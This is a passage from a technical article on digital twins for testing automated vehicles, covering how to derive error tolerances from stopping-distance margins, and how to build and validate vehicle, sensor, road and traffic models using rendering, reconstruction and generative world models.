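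The method suits a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, because the definition of the programming language determines the correct output and a tester can check against it. For a twin, the correct output is what would happen on the road. Suppose the specification gives a wet road a friction coefficient of 0.7 and the software uses that value, but the real road has 0.5. The twin meets its specification, but the virtual car stops in a shorter distance than the real car would.

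The Commission distinguishes verification, which establishes whether a model complies with its specification, from validation, which establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Tool qualification mostly provides verification. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, a subset of test cases is sufficient to qualify a tool, which is reasonable when every case exercises the same logic. But a twin that is accurate for twenty crossings in dry conditions may still be inaccurate in rain, because rain involves physics that none of those crossings tested.

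A manufacturer cannot buy a twin that is already qualified for its purpose. Suppliers may provide a qualification kit with function descriptions, known errors and test reports, but the user remains fully responsible and the qualification is tied to a specific application, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021).

Tool qualification is still useful. Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification*, a page from a company that sells such services, notes that ISO 21448 assumes developers will apply the ISO 26262 method to their test tools and adapt it where necessary. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Validas treats the model, the simulator and the supporting tools separately. The ISO 26262 method fits the supporting tools well because testers can compare their output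 with known correct answers, for example when a program converts scenario files or calculates the smallest gap to a pedestrian. Developers also need to compare models of tyres, sensors and people with reality. Connecting these models is harder still, and in 2022 Schütt and colleagues knew of no widely recognised method for verifying or validating coupled models.

### From stopping distance to tolerances

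The car in the earlier example of a false pass shows how to derive tolerances from a decision. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², its stopping distance in the twin is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 12 ≈ 23.1 m

If it detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, it stops with about 7 metres to spare. That margin is all the error the twin can have, in total, before a virtual pass could hide a real collision. The engineer's task is to divide it among the properties that the twin might get wrong. One possible division is:

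| Property | In the twin | Worst case allowed in the real car | Margin used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² | 1.8 m |
| Delay | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.4 m |
| Detection distance | 30 m | 27 m | 3.0 m |
| Total | | | 6.2 m |

With all three errors at their limits, the real car needs 26.2 metres to stop and has 27, which leaves a margin of less than 0.8 metres. Any one error alone would have left almost 4 metres or more. A team that checked the models one at a time, each against its own tolerance, could easily think the result was much safer than it is.

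Engineers sometimes combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 3.8 metres instead of 6.2. This assumes that the errors rarely reach their limits together. But rain can make a road slippery and shorten a sensor's range at the same time, and an incorrect parameter affects every run. Adding the allowances in full is safer unless the team can show that the errors are independent.

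The team could divide the allowance differently. For example, cutting the detection allowance to 1.5 metres would leave enough distance to allow for real braking as weak as 5 m/s². But it makes sense to give detection the largest share because sensor models are harder to validate, and to keep the braking allowance tight because a team can measure braking cheaply on a track.

The tolerances should also depend on the direction of the error, because a twin that overstates braking produces false passes, while one that understates it produces false alarms. The team might therefore allow the twin to overstate braking by at most 0.6 m/s² but to understate it by up to 1 m/s², if the team has the resources to investigate the extra failures.

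A real twin has far more than three uncertain properties, and the Commission expects manufacturers to use sensitivity analysis to find those that most affect the output. In the simplest kind, the analyst makes a small change to one parameter and assumes that larger changes have proportional effects. Near 6 m/s², each 1 m/s² of lost braking adds about 2.7 metres to the stopping distance, so the estimated increase for a loss of 0.6 m/s² is 1.6 metres. The actual increase is 1.8 metres, because stopping distance rises faster as braking weakens.

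*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes methods that cover the whole range of each parameter. In the Morris method, engineers start from several random combinations of values and change one parameter at a time. With 40 parameters and ten starting points, this takes 410 simulation runs. Engineers can then reserve most of the margin and measuring effort for the parameters that most affect the results.

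### Why each scenario needs its own tolerances

The same errors have different consequences in different scenarios. In the invented examples below, the real car brakes at 5.4 m/s² instead of 6 and reacts 0.1 seconds late, as in the table above:

| Scenario | Speed | Detected at | Margin in the twin | Used by braking and delay errors | Left for detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 50 km/h | 30 m | 6.9 m | 3.2 m | 3.8 m |
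| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | 50 km/h | 24 m | 0.9 m | 3.2 m | None |
| Pedestrian in a car park | 30 km/h | 15 m | 5.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.6 m |

In the second scenario, the virtual car stops just in time, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h even if it detects them exactly when the twin predicts. A twin with these tolerances can support a pass in the first scenario but not in the second. The team could improve the twin until its total error is below 0.9 metres, test the second scenario on a track, or make the car approach parked vans more slowly.

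The car park can tolerate larger errors because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The European Commission limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h, and at that speed the errors in braking and delay together amount to less than half as much distance as at 50 km/h. A single tolerance for the whole twin would be too loose for the van or needlessly strict for the car park.

### Coverage, timing and records

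Coverage requirements define the conditions under which the tolerances must hold. They start from the operational design domain (ODD). For the pedestrian crossing, the team would list the speeds, road surfaces, light conditions and kinds of pedestrian, and then state which combinations need real measurements. Range limits alone are not enough, because a team could test every speed on dry asphalt and every surface at 20 km/h without ever braking hard from 50 km/h on a wet road.

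Timing matters most when real hardware or a real vehicle is connected to the simulation, because the simulation has to keep up with it. At 50 km/h, an unmodelled interface delay of 50 milliseconds corresponds to 0.7 metres of travel, half the allowance for delay in the example. A simulation that runs entirely in software can pause until a calculation finishes, but its time steps still have to be short enough to show when braking begins. Live links to a moving vehicle have their own, stricter timing limits.

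Keeping records lets someone else check the result. The Commission requires manufacturers to store every toolchain version that produced data for approval. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that test results have value in a safety case only if the methods and tools behind them have been validated. Those methods and tools include the scenario database, the software that generates test scenarios and the measuring equipment on the track, which a team might forget if it thinks only about the simulator.

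Measurement errors also take up part of the tolerance. Ciuffo and colleagues note that a model cannot be more faithful than the data it is based on. If the track equipment measures deceleration to within 0.3 m/s², measurement error alone takes up half of the 0.6 m/s² braking allowance.

### Requirements that do not work

"The twin shall be high-fidelity" is a common requirement, but any twin could be said to meet it because it doesn't specify which property must match the real vehicle, how closely, or for what decision. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) describes its twin of an off-road vehicle as high-fidelity. The twin's braking model uses a stopping distance calibrated at 60 mph (97 km/h), which may be adequate for the study's purpose of comparing versions of driving software in 128 combinations of software, weather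 and time of day. But a buyer could not tell from the label whether the twin's deceleration is within 0.6 m/s² of the real vehicle's when braking at 50 km/h on asphalt.

More realism does not necessarily make the verdicts right, either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Although 94% reported some validation or measurement, only 61 used metrics from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even using several groups of metrics does not show which differences change a test's verdict. Engineers will therefore find little published guidance on how much fidelity a decision needs, and it is usually better to derive it from the margin, as above.

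Some developers claim that their twin is credible without naming the decision it is meant to support. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports close agreement between real tests and a platform that mixes virtual and physical testing, in five scenarios: car-following, lane changes, unprotected left turns, roundabouts and junctions without signals. It concludes that the platform is reliable for developing and validating driving algorithms. The results are good evidence for vehicle movements in those scenarios, but they could not support the decision in the example because none of the scenarios is a pedestrian crossing.

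Choosing tolerances after seeing the results is harder to detect. Suppose the team measures real braking at 5.2 m/s², finds that the twin misses its tolerance of 0.6, and changes the tolerance to 1.0. The twin now passes, but the new tolerance would also accept a car that brakes at 5 m/s². If that car reacts 0.1 seconds late and detects the pedestrian 3 metres late, it needs 27.7 metres to stop but has only 27. The EU rule requires validation to show that the twin meets the threshold from the manufacturer's earlier analysis. A team may have good reasons to revise a tolerance, but they should come from changes to the decision the twin supports, such as a lower speed limit on the route. A dated record of each version would let an assessor check whether the team set the tolerance before seeing the results.

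Reusing a twin for a second decision causes trouble because that decision often looks similar to the first. A team may accept a twin for regression testing, where later track tests would probably reveal a missed fault. If it then uses the same twin to decide whether to release the software, there may be no later tests to catch the fault. The EU rule allows manufacturers to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, so they don't have to repeat sound work. The guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues includes a NASA scale on which a new release of a simulation scores lower the more its use differs from the previous use. Before reusing a twin, the team should repeat the four steps and carry over only the evidence that still applies.

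### An example of a requirement set

The requirements below are for the pedestrian in plain view. The numbers are illustrative, and another route or vehicle would need its own.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Support the decision to release one software version for uncrewed driving past the crossings on one route, alongside track tests of the same crossing |
| Scope | One adult crossing at 3 to 7 km/h and visible from at least 30 m; car at up to 50 km/h; straight, level, dry asphalt; daylight |
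| Excluded conditions | Rain, snow, fog, darkness and low sun; children and cyclists; anyone hidden until the car is closer than 30 m; worn brakes or tyres |
| Tolerances at 50 km/h | The twin may overstate braking by at most 0.6 m/s², understate delay by at most 0.1 s and overstate detection distance by at most 3 m |
| Pass rule at 50 km/h | The virtual car stops at least 6.7 m before the pedestrian |
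| Timing | Errors from time steps and interfaces count towards the 0.1 s allowance for delay |
| Repeatability | The team can rerun any test exactly from stored settings, and reports the spread of results where traffic or sensor noise is random |
| Data provenance | Every important parameter traces to a dated measurement of a named vehicle, sensor or road surface, with the accuracy of the instrument |
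| Stated uncertainty | Each stopping position comes with a range and a list of the errors that the range includes |
| Behaviour outside scope | The toolchain marks the run as invalid, gives the reason and leaves it out of the count of passes |
| Records | The team keeps the versions of all models, maps, scenarios and driving software, and the date on which it set each tolerance |

The pass rule adds the 6.2 metres of allowances to the half-metre gap that the real car must still leave, so the virtual car must stop at least 6.7 metres from the pedestrian. In the example, it stops 6.9 metres away and passes. If a later software version takes 0.02 seconds longer to react, the virtual car will stop about 0.3 metres further on, about 6.6 metres from the pedestrian, and fail.

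A simulator will usually produce a result for any input, even if it hasn't been validated for those conditions, such as a wet road. The software therefore has to enforce the rule on what the twin does outside its scope. Otherwise someone has to notice the one wet crossing among thousands of dry ones. Invalid runs also need to be counted separately, because a large number may mean the scope is too narrow for the decision.

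## Building the twin: vehicle, sensors, road and traffic

The requirements for the pedestrian crossing limit the twin's errors in braking, delay and detection distance. Braking depends on the vehicle model, detection distance on the sensor and scene models, and delay on the vehicle and its computers. A twin also needs models of other road users, because the car must respond to their movements.

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with steering, braking and vehicle motion, and 15 only with the behaviour of road users. None dealt with localization, the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

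### Vehicle dynamics

A vehicle dynamics model calculates how the car moves in response to steering, throttle and brake commands. Many times a second, it converts the commands into wheel angles and torques, works out the force at each tyre, and updates the car's speed, heading and position.

Tyre forces limit how hard the car can brake or turn. *Drifting in the Future* (2026), a study of a research car that drifts under automatic control, uses a Pacejka tyre model. This common type of model fits a curve to measured forces:

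F = D sin(C arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan(Bx))))

Here x is the tyre's slip, and B, C, D and E are constants that engineers fit to tyre measurements. The force F rises almost in proportion to slip at first, peaks at D, and then usually falls as the tyre slides. A simpler model that keeps force proportional to slip works in gentle driving but overestimates grip in an emergency stop.

The peak also depends on the road. On the wet road mentioned earlier, the specified friction coefficient of 0.7 would allow braking at up to about 6.9 m/s², but the real coefficient of 0.5 allows only 4.9 m/s². The car then needs 26.6 metres to stop from 50 km/h, instead of the 23.1 metres it needs at 6 m/s².

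Brakes lose or gain friction as they heat up. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a brake model that tracks temperature and looks up the friction between pad and disc in a map built from data. This is important for simulating a truck on a long descent, and much less important for a shuttle making a single stop. Users can switch the thermal models off to make runs more repeatable, but if a tester forgets to switch them back on, later tests will leave out brake fade.

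Actuators, the parts that carry out steering, throttle and brake commands, also take time to respond. In the racing simulator, the most significant actuator effect was dead time, the interval between a command and the start of the response. On the drifting car, the steering angle lagged its command by 140 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.9 metres. Engine torque lagged by 280 milliseconds. The researchers first tried a steering model that responds fastest at the moment the command changes. This proved inadequate, so they replaced it with a second-order model, which can represent a gradual start.

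Engineers can easily miss these delays if they work only with recordings. *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), a study of automated parking, explains that a replay can feed the measured steering and braking straight into the vehicle model. A closed-loop test has only commands, and a twin that treats a command as the response makes the car react too quickly. The test vehicle recorded both commands and responses on its data bus, so the researchers could fit a separate model to each actuator. The brake released so slowly that its model needed one second of past data instead of 50 milliseconds.

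Some parameters are hard to measure directly. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity* (2026) started from a test car's setup data and fitted other values to its recorded driving. Fitting gave the best results when the controller ran in the loop. The paper's model predicted the car's sideways deviation from its path better than an existing open-source model in almost every turn, but not in turns six and seven.

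Fitting the whole loop at once can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much tyre grip and too long a steering delay. The model would then match the recorded laps but could become inaccurate once developers changed the controller.

### What a sensor model must produce

A camera model has to produce an image with realistic exposure, blur and noise. A lidar model has to give the distance and strength of the return from each laser pulse, or sometimes no return. A radar model has to give the distance, relative speed and strength of each reflection, including those that bounce off a barrier on their way back and make an object appear where there is none.

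To build any of these models, engineers need the sensor's specifications, its exact position and angle on the car, and recordings from the real device. If a camera points 1 degree away from its calibrated direction, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears about half a metre to one side. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, turned a simulated camera in this way and found larger position errors for more distant objects.

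Some twins leave out the sensors and give the driving software a list of objects. This takes much less computation and can be enough for testing route planning, but it can't show whether the car detects a pedestrian at 27 metres or at 30. Testing detection requires simulated sensor data, which developers can produce with physics-based rendering, reconstruction of recorded drives or a generative world model.

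### Physics-based rendering

In physics-based rendering, engineers build a virtual scene out of objects and calculate what each sensor would receive from it. ADDT, a research twin built by Yu and colleagues, starts with a high-definition map. Software extracts the shape, type and position of roads, markings and signs, matches each object to a ready-made 3D model, and resizes the model to fit. A game engine then renders the camera images.

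To simulate a camera image, a renderer finds the surface visible at each pixel and calculates how much light it reflects towards the camera, given its material and the lighting. The sensor model can then add lens distortion and noise. For lidar, the software follows each laser ray to the first surface it meets and calculates the distance. It then estimates the strength of the return using that distance, the surface material and the angle at which the ray hits the surface.

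This method gives engineers the most control. They can place a camera anywhere, change one object while keeping everything else the same, and compare what the driving software detects with the true position of every object. They also don't need a recording of the situation.

Someone has to specify the reflectance of every material in the twin, and a wrong value can look normal on screen. Suppose an engineer gives a pedestrian's coat a reflectance of 40% at the lidar's wavelength, but the real coat reflects 10%. The strength of the return is proportional to reflectance and falls roughly with the square of distance, so the real coat must be at half the distance to produce an equally strong return. A lidar that can detect the virtual coat at 60 metres may detect the real one only at 30 metres.

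Rendered images also differ from real ones in ways that affect trained software. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that hand-made 3D models are expensive to produce in large numbers. A twin with a small library of models may test the car against the same few pedestrians thousands of times.

### Reconstruction of recorded drives

Reconstruction starts from a real drive instead of a library of objects. Li and colleagues built AETHER, a test environment that produces both camera and lidar data in this way:

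1. A car drives a route and records images, lidar sweeps and its own position.
2. Software represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids, called Gaussians. It keeps the background, vehicles and people separate so that they can move independently.
3. The software adjusts the Gaussians until images rendered from the recorded positions match the real ones.
4. For a new image, it places the virtual camera where the car is now. It then blends the Gaussians along each line of sight from front to back. If the nearest one has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the pixel's colour.
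5. For lidar, it finds where each ray meets the surface that the Gaussians form. A small neural network estimates the strength of the return and whether the sensor would miss it.

The result looks much more like the real place than a game engine's version, because the colours and textures come from photographs. But driving software performs differently in the reconstruction, even on the recorded route. Li and colleagues tested UniAD, a published driving system, on real and reconstructed images. Its object detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on reconstructed images from the recorded path, and 0.242 on reconstructed images from 3 metres to the side. UniAD scored lower at both positions when the images came from the older reconstruction methods in the comparison.

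The sideways move matters because a driving system under test rarely follows the recorded path exactly. From a new angle, the camera's view may include the side of a parked van that no one photographed, where the reconstruction shows blur, holes or floating fragments. AETHER uses a second neural network to repair such images. Another driving system, VAD, completed an average of 10% of its route without the repairs and 42% with them. A developer unaware of the artefacts could have blamed VAD for the whole difference.

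AETHER also marks a simulation step as trusted if the car is within a set distance of the recorded path (3 metres for UniAD, 2 for VAD) and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. In tests of four driving systems, 78% of steps met both conditions, but only 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in trusted steps. AETHER reports the remaining collisions separately because the images may have contributed to them.

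This label is useful, but it measures only the loss from leaving the recorded path. Most of UniAD's loss, 0.115 of the 0.138 points, occurs on the path. A trusted step is therefore about as good as the reconstruction gets, but it may still be much worse than real camera images.

A single average can give a misleading picture of lidar accuracy. On recorded sweeps withheld from the software, AETHER's median distance error was about 8 centimetres, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 2.85 metres. Most points were accurate and a few were badly wrong, probably where a ray just missed an edge and hit something far behind it. When a distant pedestrian returns only a handful of points, a few such errors could determine whether the car detects that person.

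A reconstruction also preserves the conditions on the day of recording. AETHER does not yet model weather or traffic lights, so a reconstruction of a drive in dry weather cannot show how the lidar would perform in rain.

### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and that produces new sensor data from this training. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It produces camera images only. Each cycle works as follows:

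1. The driving software chooses a path, and an ordinary simulator updates the positions of the car and other road users.
2. The simulator draws a simple sketch of what each camera should see, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people.
3. The network receives the sketch, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a memory of earlier images. A real photograph sets the appearance of the scene at the start.
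4. Starting from random noise, the network removes the noise in a few steps until it has a short piece of video that fits these inputs.
5. The driving software receives the images and chooses its next path.

Engineers can use such a model to create scenes that nobody has recorded, for example by turning a sunny street snowy with a text prompt or adding an unusual animal to the first image. NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, the company's reconstruction simulator, by scoring how closely a set of videos from each resembled real ones. The two were similar near the recorded path, but when the car moved further away, NuRec's quality fell sharply while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

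That score measures general resemblance to real driving video, so a video can score well even if it shows a parked van in the wrong place. No real camera recorded the view from the new path, so there is no correct image to compare the generated one with. Image quality also worsens over time. In 20-second runs, the distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

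Some events may look plausible but be physically wrong. A prompt for rain changes how the road looks but not its friction, which is set in the vehicle model, so the virtual car will brake as if the road were dry unless an engineer also changes the friction. For unusual objects that have no box in the sketch, NVIDIA trained a version of the network that works out their motion from earlier images. This process does not check whether a sliding mattress, for example, slows down at a realistic rate.

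Producing video in pieces also adds delay. In NVIDIA's tests, the driving software could change its path only every 533 milliseconds. At 50 km/h the car travels 7.4 metres in that time, more than the 6.9-metre margin in the pedestrian example. The method also needs far more computing power than reconstruction. One of NVIDIA's GB300 processors can generate video for a single camera in real time, but NVIDIA used 16 of them for its fastest four-camera version.

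Developers can combine the two approaches. NVIDIA also trained OmniDreams to clean up reconstructed images, which keeps the geometry of the real place, but NVIDIA shows only example pictures of the results. Li and colleagues warn that image repair can introduce content that is missing from the lidar data. When they tested their own repair network for this, it typically moved image content by only 0.05 pixels.

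AETHER, OmniDreams and Waymo's world model, described below, do not produce radar data. A team whose vehicle relies on radar needs a separate radar model and has to make sure all the sensors show the same objects in the same places.

### What developers have measured and what they have announced

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced its own world model in February. The company adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's path, the road layout, other road users, the weather and the time of day. Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data.

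Waymo says its model stays realistic on new routes where reconstruction breaks down, which agrees with NVIDIA's results. But it published no measurements, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also points out the lack of benchmarks and independent evaluations. It would be worth measuring how accurately the model generates lidar data from dashcam video. An ordinary camera records no lidar data, so the model has to infer all of it, and its accuracy can only be checked on a scene recorded with both sensors.

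In a published comparison, NVIDIA ran four versions of driving software through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, and the versions ranked in the same order by collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world when developers compare driving software. This goes further than the evidence, because the reference was another simulator. NVIDIA counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where it considers NuRec close to reality. Three of the four versions were also the same software with four, two or one cameras, so their order was not hard to predict.

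| System | Compared with | Main result | Still untested or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AETHER (Li and colleagues) | Recorded images and lidar sweeps | Detection falls from 0.380 to 0.265 on the recorded path | Whether its traffic behaves like real traffic |
| OmniDreams (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*) | NuRec and recorded video | Same ranking of four versions of driving software | Whether the ranking holds for real vehicles |
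| Waymo World Model (Waymo) | No published comparison | Example videos | All accuracy figures |

A ranking can help a developer choose between two versions of its software, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release one, because the better version may still be unsafe.

### The static road scene

The road model contains lanes, kerbs, signs and buildings, as well as the height and friction of the surface. Engineers usually take the layout from a high-definition map and the heights from lidar or a survey. Height errors are easy to overlook because they barely show in an image. But a car loses about 0.5 m/s² of deceleration on a 5% downhill slope, so modelling the slope as flat uses up most of the 0.6 m/s² braking allowance in the example.

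Reconstruction doesn't automatically produce an accurate road surface. When Li and colleagues read the road height from the centres of the Gaussians or from columns of them, the error was 0.3 to 1.9 metres. Calculating the height from rendered depth and correcting it with the recorded height of the car's wheels reduced the error to 5.2 centimetres along the driven route and 14.5 centimetres elsewhere. The roads were mostly flat, so the result may not hold in hilly areas.

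Many driving systems locate themselves by comparing sensor data with a stored map. If engineers build the twin from that same map, the virtual road always matches it, even where roadworks have moved the real lane markings. *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins* (Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2024) describes localization tests that add noise to satellite and motion sensors or briefly cut off the satellite signal. These tests would not reveal an outdated map, but engineers can find that problem by moving markings in the twin and leaving the vehicle's map unchanged.

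### Other road users: replayed or reactive

The simplest way to add traffic is to replay a recording. The speeds and gaps are real, but the other road users can't respond, as in any open-loop test. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may run into it. Replay can also hide mistakes, because a driver who gave way to the recorded car will still give way in the simulation, even if the new software pulls out much more aggressively.

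Reactive models calculate what each road user does next. *SimScale* (2025) distinguishes rule-based models from diffusion-based ones, which generate movements in much the same way as OmniDreams generates images. A common rule-based choice, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s\* ÷ s)²]

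In this formula, a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the speed the driver wants, s the actual gap and s\* the desired gap. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the desired gap is a minimum distance plus the distance covered in a chosen time. With a minimum distance of 2 metres and a time of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is about 23 metres at 50 km/h. It grows when the vehicle is closing in on the one ahead.

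Li and colleagues tested four driving systems in 656 pairs of runs, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that followed their recorded paths but braked for obstacles using this model. Runs with a collision that was not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all the collisions under replay were rear-end, and few followed hard braking by the tested car, so most were probably false alarms. Runs with a collision that was the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, although that difference could be due to chance.

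The lower number may not be more accurate. Unlike real drivers, who sometimes look at their phones, drivers in this model always notice the car ahead. If the software under test often brakes for no reason, reactive traffic may hide the danger and produce false passes. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their traffic matches real driving.

They also replaced one part of AETHER at a time to see how often a run's outcome changed between collision and no collision. Repeating runs unchanged altered about 5 or 6% of outcomes. Removing the image repair altered 10 to 15%, and a coarser road surface made no detectable difference. Replacing the traffic with a few simple reactive vehicles altered about half. This changed both the number of vehicles and their behaviour, so the result probably overstates the effect of the behaviour model alone. Even so, it suggests that traffic deserves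 more attention than it received in the 15 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed.

Pedestrians are harder to model because they can stop, turn back or start running at any moment. In AETHER, a pedestrian near the kerb has a certain chance of stepping out in each short interval. At a rate of 0.5 per second, for example, the chance in any tenth of a second is about 5%. The rate depends on the gap in traffic, how long the pedestrian has waited, their speed and distance from the kerb, whether there is a crossing, and whether the car is giving way.

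The researchers fitted most of these effects to recorded crossings, and the model predicted new crossings better than a constant rate did. But the recordings contained few examples of cars giving way, so the researchers chose the size of that effect themselves. When the tested car gave way, the virtual pedestrians crossed earlier in 92% of cases, which partly reflects this assumption. The virtual pedestrians also reacted every time the car changed its behaviour, so they were more attentive than many real pedestrians.

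A scripted pedestrian, who steps out at a set time or distance, is less realistic than a reactive one but easier to control. For the crossing in the earlier requirements, a team could use scripted pedestrians to check the stopping margin at each speed, and reactive ones to find situations that nobody thought to script.

### Computers and timing

The same driving software can take longer to respond on the vehicle's computer than on a powerful workstation. A twin that omits this difference understates the delay. Engineers can measure processing times on the vehicle's computer and add them to the simulation, or connect that computer to the simulation in a hardware-in-the-loop test.

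Yu and colleagues did the latter with ADDT. They ran the same software in the twin and on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and compared processing times. The two distributions were close, with a divergence of 0.1 on a scale where 0 means identical. They then added more objects than the recordings contained and found that processing always took longer than 100 milliseconds when an image contained more than 40. That figure applies to their software and hardware, but any team could look for its own limit in the same way if its twin includes busy streets.

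Missing data can matter as much as slow processing. When ADDT dropped 1% of camera images, the car completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres without leaving its lane or crashing, but only 55% when ADDT dropped 10%. Following another vehicle was much less sensitive to missing images, with 94% success at the 10% rate.

A car also contains dozens of smaller control units that exchange messages. Pikner and colleagues simulate the control units and data network of iseAuto, an automated shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology. Engineers can't simply edit recorded messages instead, because the messages contain counters and checksums that reveal changes. If the researchers switch off the simulated steering unit, the virtual wheels stop responding. They can also connect a real control unit to the simulated network and test it while the virtual shuttle drives.

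### One standard architecture and two research twins

Developers also have to decide where each of these parts runs and how the parts exchange data. According to Ramdhan and colleagues, ISO 23247, published in 2021 for manufacturing, is the only architecture standard specific to digital twins. It divides a system into the physical object, a part that collects data from the object and controls it, the digital twin, and a user interface. It leaves developers to choose the software and communication methods.

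Ramdhan and colleagues used the standard for their one-tenth-scale car and found it a helpful starting point. They departed from it by running lidar processing and motor control on the car, because a car, unlike many of the objects the standard covers, has its own computers. They conclude that the architecture is insufficient for safety-critical uses and recommend drawing on safety standards such as ISO 26262. Their twin exchanged data with the physical car, but they do not report how closely its predictions matched the car's movements.

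ADDT combines a road map, scripted traffic, sensor models and a commercial simulator of vehicle dynamics, and can inject faults into sensors and processors. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues flipped individual bits in the software that controls the car. The car's success rate in sharp turns fell from 91% with one fault to 67% with five. They compared only the processing times with recorded data from real driving, and all the driving results come from simulation. They call the platform high-fidelity, but in their comparison with other tools they rate its models of the environment, vehicle and sensors as "basic/limited". The results are therefore more useful for choosing which faults to study further than for estimating how often a real car would crash.

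Liu's framework of July 2026 has five layers: the physical world, data, virtual models, driving software and safety evaluation. The data layer puts measurements that arrive at different rates on a common timeline, so that a replay doesn't combine a car's position from one moment with a traffic light's state from another. The evaluation layer calculates a "risk field", which gives each point around the car a value based on nearby obstacles, lane position, road edges and comfort.

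The risk from another vehicle falls with distance and rises with relative speed. Lane risk is the squared ratio of the car's distance from the lane centre to half the lane's width. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 0.9 metres off centre has a lane risk of 0.25, and a car centred on the lane line has a lane risk of 1. Developers can use these values to find near misses, which a count of collisions leaves out, and to train driving software to avoid them.

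Liu tested the framework only in simulation and leaves comparison with real driving logs to future work. Liu also warns that if a twin underestimates sensor noise or the unpredictability of other road users, it may lead to overconfident conclusions about safety.

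## Checking the models one by one

Tolerances are only useful if someone checks that the models meet them. ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover validating individual models, so the manufacturer has to gather that evidence separately. Engineers usually work in five steps: they check the code, estimate the numerical error, find the parameters that matter, calibrate those parameters, and compare the finished model with new measurements. The order is important because a fault missed in an early step can be mistaken for a physical effect in a later one.

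### The five steps

Code verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Engineers give it a problem with a known answer. For example, a car that brakes at a constant 6 m/s² from 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) must stop in 13.9² ÷ 12 = 16.1 metres, not counting the delay before braking. If the program gives 14 metres, it contains a mistake, perhaps a wrong unit. This check needs no road data. Road data are a poor way to find such mistakes, because engineers can often make a wrongly coded model fit the data by adjusting a parameter.

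A program without mistakes still gives an approximate answer, because it moves the car forward in small time steps. If it calculates each new position from the speed at the start of the step, the virtual car stops in 16.8 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and in 16.45 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. Halving the step has halved the error, as expected for this method, and continuing the trend to a step of zero gives 16.1 metres. Engineers can estimate the error this way even when nobody knows the exact answer, as with a full tyre model. If the program instead updates the speed before moving the car, steps of 0.1 seconds give 15.4 metres, which is a dangerous error because the virtual car stops 0.7 metres too soon.

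Sensitivity analysis shows which parameters need careful measurement, but not whether their values are right. For each parameter, the Morris method, described earlier, measures the average size of its effect and how much that effect varies. The average shows how much the parameter matters, and the variation shows whether its effect depends on its own value or on other parameters. For example, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h but only 0.8 metres at 30 km/h.

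*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* warns that an analysis of small changes around one point can't distinguish a minimum from a point where the curve briefly flattens. A similar problem arises with tyres, because the force curve is flat at the slip that gives the most grip. The analysis would find that slip has no influence there, even though grip falls on both sides. The worst outcome is to dismiss a parameter that matters, because nobody will look at it again. The paper describes a variant of the Morris method that reduces this risk by using extra runs for the parameters that seem weakest.

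Sobol indices are more precise. They divide the variation in an output among the parameters and their interactions, but they need many more runs and assume that the parameters vary independently. Rain breaks that assumption when it reduces both tyre grip and lidar range.

In calibration, engineers adjust the important parameters until the model fits a set of measurements. This gives them values for parameters they can't measure directly, but it can also show that no values fit. If the best-fitting brake model matches stops from 30 km/h but always stops too early from 80 km/h, its equations probably leave something out, such as the heating of the brakes.

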